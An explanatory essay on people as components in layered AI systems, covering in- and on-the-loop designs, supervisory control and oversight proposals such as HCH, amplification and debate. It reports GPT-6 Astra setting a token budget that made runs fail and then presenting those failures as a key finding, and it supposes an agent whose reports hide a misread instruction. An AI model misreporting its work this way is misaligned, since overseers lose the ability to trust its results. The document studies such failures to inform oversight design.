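# Humans as components in layered AI systems

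## What it means to make a person part of an AI system

Some AI systems include a person as a component. The software sends that person a question, a plan or a request for approval, waits for a reply, and uses it to continue. This arrangement appears in office software, robotics and driverless taxi fleets, and engineers have several overlapping names for it.

Suppose a company's employees file 400 expense claims a week and an AI agent handles them. An agent here is software built around a language model that can take actions, such as opening files or ordering payments, as well as write text. The agent reads each receipt, compares it with the company's travel policy, and pays any claim under €200 that clearly fits. About 40 claims a week don't qualify, for example because a hotel bill exceeds the nightly limit or a dinner receipt shows six meals when the claim names two guests. The agent sends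 each of these claims to a reviewer in the finance department, along with the receipt, the rule at issue and a proposed decision. The reviewer can approve the claim, reject it, or ask the employee for more information. The claim stays open until the reviewer answers.

The company is invented, but the design is ordinary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends much the same design, in which the agent acts alone below a spending limit. Above that limit, it pauses, sends a notice by email or chat, and resumes once someone approves.

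The reviewer is a human component, meaning a person who receives defined inputs from an automated system and returns outputs that the system acts on. The orchestrator is the software that splits up a task, sends the parts to models, tools or people, and combines the results. In the expense system, it splits the work on a claim into reading the receipt, looking up the policy and checking for duplicates, and it treats the reviewer as another place to send a part. *LIFE* (2026), a proposed design for agent systems, also gives the orchestrator the rules for when to stop and when to escalate (pass a matter upward).

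A finance director above the reviewer revises the travel policy every quarter. The director, reviewer and agent are in different layers. A layer is a level of a system that sets goals or limits for the level below and usually works more slowly. The director works in months, the reviewer in hours and the agent in seconds.

For those 40 claims the reviewer is in the loop, because the system cannot complete the payment step without a person's input. If the agent instead listed the day's doubtful payments at noon and sent the money at six unless the reviewer crossed one out, the reviewer would be on the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) makes the same distinction. It recommends having a person in the loop for separate decisions with long gaps between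 them, such as planning a trajectory, and on the loop where a person may be too slow to approve every action. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the European Union's AI Act, uses the terms more loosely, with "on the loop" for monitoring and "in the loop" for active participation in a decision, and doesn't say whether the system has to wait. Either label fits a step better than a whole system, since the expense agent also pays 360 claims a week with nobody in the loop.

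### What separates a component from a user

The employee who files a claim also deals with the agent, but as a user. She starts the exchange, wants something from it, and judges the result herself. But the system starts the exchange with the reviewer, the inputs and outputs have a specified form, and the system's next step depends on the reviewer's answer.

Rinderle-Ma, Mangler and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Orchestration and Orchestration of Agents*, formally define the first of these. They list a system's AI agents, human agents and other services side by side, then classify human involvement as implicit, when people monitor or supply input, or explicit, when the system invokes a person. Only explicit involvement makes someone a component. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with people, includes a setting called "equal partnership", though the name seems to overstate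 people's role. The agent may ask people for clarification, feedback or approval, but by default people cannot initiate anything.

The other two conditions describe an interface. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026), the agent produces a structured request containing the task's state, the proposed action, the agent's confidence and any constraints. A separate service finds the right person and delivers the request, and the agent resumes when it receives the answer.

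A person in an AI system still doesn't behave like software. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) model people as tools that an agent can call, but note that people respond at unpredictable speeds, vary in their answers, and may refuse or negotiate. They give three reasons to call a person anyway: the person may have a capability the agent lacks, information it cannot get, or authority it does not hold. The expense reviewer can supply all three: a judgment about whether a dinner was really client entertainment, the knowledge that a rail strike forced the extra hotel night, and the right to waive a rule.

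Some cases put more strain on the definition.

A driver following satnav is a user taking advice rather than a component, even though each instruction depends on where the car went after the last one. The driver chose the destination, and the device doesn't require an answer. It reads the car's position and recalculates if the driver ignores an instruction. The driving may be identical for a courier whose dispatch system assigns each stop and withholds the next until the courier scans a parcel, but the courier meets all three conditions.

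A manager who reads a weekly report on expense payments meets only one of the conditions for being a component, which is that the system starts the exchange. Nobody has specified what she should send back, and the software runs the same way whether she studies the report or deletes it. She might call someone and have the policy changed, but she would be influencing the system from outside it. She is barely on the loop, if at all, because last week's payments have already gone out. For the reviewer with the noon list, the system treats silence as an instruction to pay, and the six o'clock step depends on it. That reviewer still counts as a component, though a weaker one than a reviewer whose answer the system must wait for.

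Whether a worker who labels training data is part of an AI system depends on which system is meant. In active learning, a method of training models on fewer examples, the algorithm selects the items it is least certain about, sends them to a person for labels and trains on the answers. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, describe people in this role as oracles for labelling data. Such a worker is a component of the training system but not of the finished model, which does not need her input to run, however much her labels shaped it. Someone who tags an archive of photographs before anyone has decided what to train on it supplies data but is not part of either system.

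### Three positions

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes delegation between people and agents as repeatedly reversing direction in practice. People usually describe delegation as running one way, from a person with a goal to an agent that pursues it.

The 2026 review of AI agents lists requests for missing information, approval of an irreversible step, a decision when two policies conflict, credentials, and physical work. The person who receives such a request can be at the top, middle or bottom of a system.

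At the top, a person sets goals and approves plans. If the expense agent proposes raising its own payment limit from €200 to €300 and waits for the finance director's consent, the director is a component at this level. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) describes a human coordinator who specifies goals, triggers workflows, reviews outputs and intervenes only when necessary, which is close to what engineers call supervisory control. Only part of that job meets the test above. The coordinator is a user while she triggers a workflow and becomes a component when it sends back a plan and waits for her decision, so she can switch roles several times in an hour.

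The expense reviewer works in the middle, deciding cases that the rules don't settle. At the bottom, a person acts or observes in the physical world. For example, the agent might ask a mailroom clerk to open an envelope and photograph a faded receipt. Agents can now also hire strangers for such errands through online marketplaces. The sections that follow deal mainly with the top and the middle, where the person's answer directs the software, rather than the bottom, where the software mostly directs the person.

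### Where the idea comes from

Writers on the subject often begin with *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (March 1960), in which the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a close working partnership between people and computers. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. His evidence was a 1957 record of his own working hours, which he admitted was a sample of one. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time had gone on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form.

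Licklider also gave people the job of handling very improbable situations, reasoning that many rare events can together be too probable to neglect. In the expense reviewer's week, no single kind of oddity is common, but together they make up a tenth of the claims.

Licklider distinguished the symbiosis he advocated from an arrangement much closer to using people as components. In some large computer-centred systems of his day, he wrote, automation had replaced most of the operators, and those who remained were "there more to help than to be helped", mainly doing what had proved infeasible to automate. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines" and regarded them as attempts at full automation that had fallen short. A reviewer who receives whatever an AI agent cannot settle resembles those remaining operators at least as much as she resembles a partner in symbiosis.

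Human-based computation deliberately reverses the usual roles of person and computer. When a program reaches a step it cannot perform, it sends the step to a person and continues with the answer. Luis von Ahn's 2005 dissertation inspired the modern use of the term "human computation". In a summary of his work, *Human Computation*, he described his approach as treating "human brains as processors in a distributed system". In his ESP Game, players labelled images for fun, and the program used agreement between players to check the labels. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a market for small tasks, developers' programs could post work automatically. About 90 percent of the tasks paid ten cents or less, according to Quinn and Bederson's 2011 survey, *Human Computation*.

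Quinn and Bederson found that definitions of the field shared two criteria: the problem is one that a computer might someday solve, and the system directs the human participation. They therefore excluded Wikipedia, whose authors choose what to write about, and Google's PageRank algorithm, which ranks web pages using links that people made without direction from the system. They allowed for a single translator working on demand, so a crowd is not essential. The second criterion applies directly to human components. The first is too narrow for the expense reviewer, who may be there because the company wants an authorised person to waive a rule. A more capable model would not by itself change that.

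Tang and colleagues tested a recent version of the reversal on 32 people, half planning trips and half writing story outlines. Each participant did one task by leading a conversation with an AI system, and a comparable task in which an AI agent led and called on them at decision points. When the agent led, accuracy in trip planning rose from about 73 to 87 percent, and an automated quality score for the stories rose from about 59 to 68. The agent-led version also included guidance and prompting meant to draw people out, so better questions may have contributed to the gain along with the change of leader. The participants were also planning and writing to their own preferences, which made them users as well as components and gave them more of a stake in each answer than an expense reviewer has.

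### Who makes the decision

Natarajan and colleagues argue that many systems described as "human in the loop" are actually "AI in the loop", meaning that the person decides and the AI assists. A video recommender that takes corrections from people is human in the loop, because the AI still selects what to show. An AI system that advises a physician is AI in the loop. If the physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury, the system might suggest reconsidering because of the diabetes, and the physician can either change the prescription or reply that the acute pain matters more.

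Their clearest test is whether the process would exist without the AI. If the expense reviewer decided all 400 claims and the agent only attached notes about suspicious receipts, the work would continue without the agent, though more slowly, so this version is AI in the loop. In the original design, switching the agent off stops the payments and leaves the reviewer waiting for messages. The two versions also call for different measurements. For the original, the company can count how often the agent pays correctly. For the note-writing version, it is more useful to compare the reviewer's decisions with and without the notes. An accurate agent whose notes nobody understands would score badly on that comparison.

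The distinction is sound, but it is harder to apply to real tasks than the two cases suggest. Natarajan and colleagues classify fraud detection as a job for automation, with the AI flagging transactions and people confirming them. But if nothing happens to a flagged transaction until a person confirms it, that person arguably makes the decision that matters. Classifying a task therefore requires knowing what the system does before and after the person answers, not just what the task is called. Natarajan and colleagues also use "human in the loop" more broadly than the strict sense defined earlier, to cover any system in which the AI drives the decisions and people guide or correct it, even if the system would carry on without them.

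A system can move from one arrangement to the other over time. Cheng and Cheng expect this to happen as agents gain the ability to act, and they suggest treating repeated approvals of similar actions as a sign that the system could safely automate them. The expense company might make this change without any one large decision. In the first year, the reviewer decides 400 claims a week with the agent's notes beside them. In the second, she answers questions about 40 a week, and by the third, if her approvals are still used to update the rules, perhaps about ten.

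## Why designers put the person in the slow upper layer

In the expense system, the agent acts within seconds, while the people above it take hours or months. Engineers arranged people and machines this way decades before language models existed, mainly because of delay. A person who responds late can still choose where a machine should go but can't steer it along the way.

Suppose a delivery robot carries groceries along city pavements. Its lowest control loop measures how far the robot has strayed from its path ten times a second and turns the wheels to correct the error. A slower loop sets that path every second or so, for example to pass a parked scooter on the left. A third loop chooses the route and changes it when scaffolding blocks a street. Each of the upper two loops sends a target to the loop below it and receives a report, so the wheel controller can work without the customer's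 address and the route planner can ignore details such as a crack under the left wheel.

The layers are in this order because errors grow with delay. If bumps and slopes push the robot sideways by at most *d* metres per second, and a correction takes effect *t* seconds after the push, the error can reach *d* × *t* metres. If *d* is 0.05, a machine loop with a delay of 0.1 seconds keeps the robot within half a centimetre of its path. If a remote person takes 30 seconds to give a usable answer after the system's request, the robot can drift 1.5 metres, which on many pavements would put it in the road.

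The same formula gives the longest safe delay for a loop. If the robot can safely stray 30 centimetres, something has to correct it within six seconds, and the remote person could steer only if the drift stayed below one centimetre per second. The finance director can act far more slowly. If hotel prices rise by €12 a year and she revises the nightly limit every quarter, the limit is never more than about €3 out of date. A person can therefore run any loop in which conditions drift slowly compared with the error the system can tolerate. These loops are usually, but not always, near the top.

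### From remote hands to layered robots

The formula assumes that the controller allows for corrections already sent but not yet visible, which people find hard. In the 1960s, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan at MIT studied people operating mechanical hands at a distance. The problem mattered for work on the Moon, where a radio signal from Earth takes about 2.6 seconds to make the round trip. An operator who steers continuously under such a delay keeps correcting errors that earlier commands have already fixed. Ferrell found that operators instead made a small movement, stopped, and waited to see the result. This was stable but slow, since a job of 20 movements on the Moon would include about 52 seconds of waiting.

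Ferrell and Sheridan's *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1967) proposed that the operator send goals, such as grasping a block, and that a computer at the far end control the movement. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, a person sets goals and intervenes now and then while automation runs the fast loops. Sheridan later wrote that the computer "itself closes an autonomous control loop". The signal still takes 2.6 seconds, but the operator waits once per instruction instead of once per movement, and the delay no longer makes the hand unstable.

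Supervisory control also let engineers automate the parts of a job they understood and leave the rest to the supervisor, without first solving the whole problem. The supervisor can then end up like the operators Licklider described, who were left with the tasks that could not be automated.

Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, worked on robots with no operator. Many earlier mobile robots built a model of their surroundings, planned a route through it and only then moved, which made them slow. His *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986) introduced the subsumption architecture, in which each layer has its own path from sensors to motors. The lowest layer avoids obstacles, the next makes the robot wander, and another sends it towards distant places. A higher layer takes over by replacing signals in a lower one. If the higher layers fail, the robot still avoids obstacles.

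That last property is useful when the top layer is a person who may not reply, because the lower layers can supply a safe default if no answer arrives in time. Brooks argued against central planning, though, so his work supports quick, independent lower layers more than it supports a deliberate planner above them.

The planner returned in three-layer architectures. Erann Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) described a design that several robotics groups had reached independently. A controller reacts to sensor readings and keeps almost no memory. A sequencer chooses the next behaviour using a record of what has happened. A deliberator uses predictions to produce plans or respond to queries from the sequencer, and can take a long time because the other two layers keep the robot going. Gat's deliberator was software, but a person who is asked whether a robot should cross the road or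 turn back when it meets scaffolding has nearly the same job.

Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, divides the same stack into deliberative, executive and reactive layers, and suggests that people make strategic decisions while AI agents handle tactical execution. He argues that this mirrors real management structures and lets people contribute their expertise and intent. The resemblance to management structures seems a weak reason by itself, since those structures developed around the abilities of people. Calculating the delays gives a better reason to put the person in the upper layer.

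### Delay and inaccuracy together

A controller can also be on time and wrong. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, which the journal PNAS published in 2021, model both kinds of error using a mountain biker on a bumpy, winding trail. The rider's distance *x* from the centre of the trail changes at each time step:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + *w*(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

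Here *w* is the push from a bump or bend, at most one unit per step, and *u* is the rider's correction. No controller can guarantee a worst-case error smaller than

max(0, *T*) + 1/(2ᴿ − 1)

The first term is *d* × *t* again, with *d* equal to one unit per step and *t* equal to *T*, the total delay in steps. The second term is the inaccuracy, which depends on *R*, the number of bits the controller can transmit per step. One bit allows two possible corrections and adds a full unit of error, while five bits allow 32 and add about 0.03 units.

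*T* is the signalling delay plus other internal delays, minus the advance warning. A rider who sees a bend two seconds ahead loses nothing by taking one second to plan for it. Bumps usually come without warning, so every moment of delay adds to the error.

A nerve of a given thickness can hold a few thick, fast fibres or many thin, slow ones, so the body can't make every nerve both fast and accurate. The nerve that helps steady the eyes when the head moves has about 20,000 fibres and is part of a loop with a delay of roughly 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million much thinner fibres, and its loop takes about 100 milliseconds.

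A small example shows the benefit of combining a fast path with a slow one. Suppose the fast path has a delay of one step and carries one bit per step, while the slow path has a delay of five steps and carries five bits per step. Suppose also that bumps and bends are equally large, the rider sees bends more than five steps ahead, and there are no other delays.

| Path for bumps | Path for bends | Error from bumps | Error from bends | Total |
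|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Slow | 2.00 | 0.03 | 2.03 |
| Fast | Fast | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Slow | Slow | 5.03 | 0.03 | 5.06 |
| Slow | Fast | 5.03 | 1.00 | 6.03 |

Nakahira and colleagues call this gain a "diversity-enabled sweet spot". *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) extends the idea of layered control to the immune system. In engineering, a fast reflex layer allows the layer above it to be slower, so the upper layer can include a person who needs 30 seconds to respond.

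The steering experiment tested whether the errors from two layers add up. Four participants used a gaming wheel to follow a winding trail that scrolled down a screen. In one task, a motor imitated bumps by pushing the wheel for half a second at a time. In another, the trail swung left and right at angles of 10 to 80 degrees, at random intervals. A combined task had both. Its error correlated with the sum of the errors from the separate tasks, with a coefficient of 0.57, and did not differ significantly from that sum.

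A second experiment tested delay and inaccuracy within the control loop. The software shifted the timing, from 0.8 seconds of extra warning to 0.4 seconds of added delay, restricted the wheel to between one and seven bits, or did both. Each setting lasted 30 seconds, and the analysis left out the first ten. After allowing for the error participants made anyway, the combined error was again roughly the sum of the errors from delay and inaccuracy.

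This is modest support. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation, and a test on four people could easily miss a real difference. The experiments also didn't compare mixed layers with uniform ones, so the advantage in the table comes from the model. The participants sat still, and Nakahira and colleagues note that the errors may not add together when bumps disturb the rider's view. A remote supervisor's view could easily be disturbed too, because the storm that makes a pavement slippery may also break up the video.

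### The argument for a person on top

None of this yet says that the upper layer should be human. The usual argument for that needs four premises:

1. Upper-layer decisions tolerate delay.
2. They need judgment more than speed.
3. People judge them better than machines do.
4. The lower layers carry out the decision faithfully.

Whether a decision tolerates delay depends on both the decision's level and how early the question arrives. If the delivery robot moves at one metre per second and detects the scaffolding from 40 metres away, a 30-second answer arrives before the robot reaches it. If the robot detects the scaffolding only at the barrier, it has to stand still for 30 seconds, which is harmless on a pavement.

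An aircraft can't stop and wait while its crew makes a decision. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after take-off from New York, and the crew had to choose where to come down. Choosing a destination is about as high-level as a flight decision gets, yet the aircraft was in the Hudson River within about three and a half minutes. In simulator runs for the National Transportation Safety Board's 2010 report, some pilots who turned back at once reached a runway, but a run that allowed 35 seconds for recognising the problem and deciding ended in a crash.

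The decision to shut a system down can be just as urgent. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders into the stock market. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. At that rate, 30 seconds spent deciding cost about $5 million. Staff initially made the problem worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly.

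Designers can sometimes move an urgent decision to a calmer time. A person could have set a loss limit the week before, at which the software would automatically stop trading. People would still have made the high-level choice, but nobody would have had to answer a request during the emergency. This works only for emergencies that someone has anticipated. Waiting for people can also cause problems when there is no emergency. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the AI company Anthropic, and queues like that can use up any spare time the upper layer had.

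The second premise, that these decisions need judgment more than speed, is true of many but not all. Planning routes for 200 delivery robots, for example, is an upper-layer task that mostly needs calculation. In the biking model, a slow layer is worth having only because it is accurate. A reviewer who takes four hours and then guesses adds error from both the delay and the guess.

AI models can be slow too. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) cites measurements of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model on one index of AI ability. The model took more than four minutes to begin an answer and an average of 45 minutes per benchmark task. A person who replies in 30 seconds would be faster. Either a person or a model can work in a slow upper layer, so the case for using a person depends heavily on which of them has better judgment.

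Good judgment at the top also achieves little if the lower layers distort it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how the research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, including a pilot experiment run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra set the token budget, a cap on the amount of text a model may process or produce, so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A research director who had approved the plan would have received a false result and might have based the next plan on it.

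This sort of failure is less likely when the instruction is a number. A sensor can check whether the robot's wheel controller stays within 30 centimetres of its path. But suppose the finance director tells the expense agent to be lenient about rail strikes, and it begins paying every claim that mentions one. The agent has followed her words, and its reports may show nothing wrong. It is fair to assume that the control loops Sheridan and Gat had in mind execute instructions faithfully, but much less safe to assume this of agents that take goals in ordinary language. The director's position doesn't guarantee her effective control, which here means being able to notice the problem and change it.

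### Do people still judge better?

Epoch's tests are the best recent evidence of where models still fall short, at least in research. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks ranging from graphic design to short research articles. Graders held the models to Epoch's standards for its employees, so a score of 100 percent would mean a model could take over the task. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Hong and colleagues found the models better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that involved judgment. For instance, the models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

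Newer models didn't change the overall result. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI ability, met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious weakness in an upper layer, where much of the job is telling good plans from poor ones.

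These are one organisation's tasks, and its own staff set the standard, which many human reviewers would probably fail to meet too. Models are also getting better at this work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and in November two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Anthropic's figures suggest the opposite. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from below 1 percent in February. If that is roughly right, people at a leading AI company took six months to hand over a quarter of their research and development work, which involves many upper-layer decisions.

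The estimate is weaker evidence about judgment than it first appears. Anthropic used ratings from its own models, and knowing who led the work doesn't show that a person would have led it worse. A company may hand work to a model because it is faster or cheaper. People also kept the lead on most of the work and supervised the rest.

The two findings are compatible if machines are taking over decisions within projects faster than they are learning to choose the projects. Other evidence fits that reading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20 percent success at reproducing published research to saturating the benchmark in fifteen months, but someone else had already chosen the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about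 twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but someone must decide what a task should achieve before it can be well specified. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, found most informative.

The third premise, that people judge better, still seems true of open-ended research choices, but it is already failing for some narrower ones. A designer who puts a person in the upper layer only for that reason should expect to revisit the decision, perhaps within months.

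### If machines judge better

Part of the argument doesn't depend on accuracy, so it would still hold if models became better than people at all of this. Suppose the expense company could spend money on either better hotels or wages. A model might perfectly forecast the effects of each choice, but the company would still have to decide which it wanted. People can have goals of their own and live with the results, which gives them a reason to set the goals even when a machine is better at pursuing them.

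A person may also have legitimacy, meaning a recognised right to decide. The board appointed the finance director and can dismiss her, and an employee who thinks the policy is unfair can complain to her. A model wouldn't gain that right just by writing better travel policies. The board could delegate the decision to it, but people would still have chosen to delegate.

Goals and plans are hard to separate. The decision to route delivery robots past a school at three in the afternoon is also a decision about how much risk to children is acceptable for a faster delivery. A person who gives up all the planning therefore gives up some control over the goals. A model might even predict the board's wishes better than the director does, in which case she would keep the right to approve a policy but have little to add to it.

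The remaining arguments for using a person also support keeping the director's job more than the reviewer's. They support having a person set the travel policy each quarter and waive a rule when only an authorised person may do so. They give the company little reason to keep asking a person whether two receipts are duplicates once the software can judge that better.

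## Proposals that build a larger reasoner around human judgment

A finance director can keep the right to approve a travel policy but be unable to tell whether it is any good, especially if a model wrote it. Some AI safety researchers have tried to address this problem by building a larger system around one person's judgment. People answer questions small enough for them to handle, and the system combines their answers into a result that none of them could have produced or checked alone.

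The best-known design is HCH, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016. The name is recursive, like the process, and stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person, Hugh, has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. When Hugh asks it something, he is in effect asking a copy of himself, who can ask further copies, and so on without end. Nobody could build this, but Christiano offered it as a precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment".

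Suppose a city asks Hugh which of two designs for a transit system is better. He might ask one copy which design would be more useful to passengers, another which would cost less, and a third what could go wrong with each. The copy working on cost might ask other copies about construction, maintenance and disruption to residents. Hugh then combines the answers, which involves deciding how much disruption a faster journey is worth. In the expense system, the orchestrator splits up the task and gives the reviewer one part, but here Hugh splits up the task himself, so his values affect the result at every split as well as at the end.

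### The cost of a tree of people

A version with real people must limit the number of levels. If everyone asks three subquestions and the tree has four levels below Hugh, it contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 human answers. At 15 minutes each, one question takes about 30 hours of work. Even with 81 people working in parallel, it would take about 75 minutes, which is fine for a transit plan but too slow for a delivery robot waiting at a barrier.

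*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) also uses the transit example, but proposes replacing most of these people with a model. In its method, iterated amplification, a person answers questions with help from several copies of the current model, the model learns to give their joint answers, and the process repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this imitative amplification and adds a safeguard in which the person, with the model's help, inspects the model whenever the training target changes.

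Suppose the training works perfectly. The first round teaches the model to answer as Hugh would alone. The second teaches it to answer as Hugh would after consulting three copies of that model, and by the fourth round it imitates a tree of 40 people. If Hugh then asks the model three questions and uses the replies to write a single answer, that answer matches what 121 people would have produced (1 + 3 × 40).

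Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computational puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. The model learned them almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries about how to split up and recombine questions, depending on the puzzle, while direct training required tens of millions of correct answers. At 15 minutes a query, one person would need 6,000 hours, or about three working years, to answer 24,000 queries. In the tests, a hand-written program did the splitting instead of a person, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can break up real questions.

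Hugh is a human component during training, but the system consults him less and less as a second model learns to imitate how he chooses subquestions and combines answers. The finished model's answers are shaped by his judgment, but it can produce them without him, so he has no chance to refuse one.

### Errors and checking

If each of the 121 answers has a 0.98 probability of being right, and the final answer is right only if all of them are, the chance of success is 0.98¹²¹, or about 9 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, people could make only about one mistake in 1,150 answers. A chain of ten steps at the original accuracy would succeed about 82 percent of the time. This may be one reason companies keep AI agents on short runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 percent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened.

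Requiring every answer to be right is too strict. A copy who overestimates maintenance costs by 5 percent probably won't change which transit design wins. But other errors spread. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes contamination, in which an agent keeps a wrong result and reuses it, and cascades, in which one error affects several later steps. If Hugh's first split leaves out disabled passengers, that omission may remain even with 120 correct answers below him.

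Error checking can greatly improve the odds. In the table below, each person is still right 98 percent of the time on an ordinary question, and a majority vote fails if two of three people are wrong.

| Method | Human answers | Hours of work | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 121 | 30 | 9% |
| Repeat the whole tree until the final answer passes a perfect check | about 1,400 on average | about 350 | 100% |
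| Three people answer every question and the majority wins | 363 | 91 | 87% |
| Majority vote, but one question in 200 misleads everyone | 363 | 91 | 47% |

Voting at each step takes about a quarter as much work as repeating the tree, because it stops an error before anyone builds on it. Voting works only if the voters make different mistakes. HCH is poorly suited to it because every copy is Hugh and has the same blind spots. A group of people with different backgrounds would be safer, although their answer would no longer define Hugh's judgment.

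### Trials with people

The research nonprofit Ought spent several years studying whether real people can divide up thinking like this. Ought (2018) called the approach factored cognition and explained it as breaking the work of answering a difficult question into small pieces for people "who don't know the big picture".

An early trial used a chain of people instead of a tree. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that in late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on math puzzles that would each have taken one programmer 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each player had ten minutes before passing the notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. After 48 hours of work in total, the players solved four of the 40 puzzles. In the longest chain, a one-line bug survived until the 41st and last player because ten minutes wasn't enough to understand the code and find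 the bug.

The low score is weak evidence against the idea, because the volunteers were new to this way of working and 15 of the puzzles had chains of five people or fewer. The players' reports are more useful. One player sometimes spent the whole ten minutes reading, and made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Somebody had to understand the problem well enough to create that job, which left less time to solve it.

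Checking an argument might be easier to divide among people than solving a problem. Ought (2020) tested this with 49 claims about film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read the whole review, made a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported it with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Other participants then judged single steps without seeing the rest, making 2,722 judgments in all. The system accepted a claim only if every step seemed sound.

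Participants who saw only a claim did no better than chance. With the full set of steps, the best settings accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so an accepted claim was usually true, but most true claims were rejected. Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and a different setting lowered overall accuracy from 69 to 59 percent.

The judgments also varied widely for the same step, and participants tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50 percent, even when an expert had deliberately written a false claim. Voting can't remove an error that most voters share, and Ought did better by giving weight to the most sceptical judgments than it would have by averaging.

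### Debate

Debate instead uses an AI to find the bad step. In the 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. Each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge should be able to concentrate on the points in dispute.

In theory this saves a great deal of human effort. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes out the result of every step in a calculation, and the other points to a step that it considers wrong. The judge reads which step that is, then checks its output against its two inputs. For a calculation with *s* steps, this takes at most

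log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. A calculation with about a million steps needs 23 bits, of which 20 only identify the disputed step. Applied loosely to Hugh's tree, a judge would check one answer instead of 121.

The result depends on debaters who never miss an error and on steps with definite answers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) similarly simplifies human judgment by treating it as an oracle that returns a fixed yes or no to each question. Human judges are less reliable. Experiments with short debates in 2022 found no improvement in judges' accuracy, and studies in 2023 and 2024 found benefits mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see.

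Two later studies tested people who started with strong or mistaken beliefs. Both compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong about half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims over three rounds of argument and could question the AI systems. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views, but 4.7 points and not statistically significant for the sceptics.

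A lone adviser did the most harm to people who were already right. When it argued against a correct answer, only 49 percent of judgments stayed correct. This is a reason to be careful about designs where a person hears from only one persuasive model.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people answered questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Roughly half began with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those who questioned a single adviser.

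Debate therefore took people from worse than guessing to somewhat better. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3 percent, while a group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61 to 75 percent, but only 28 percent of the judgments remained.

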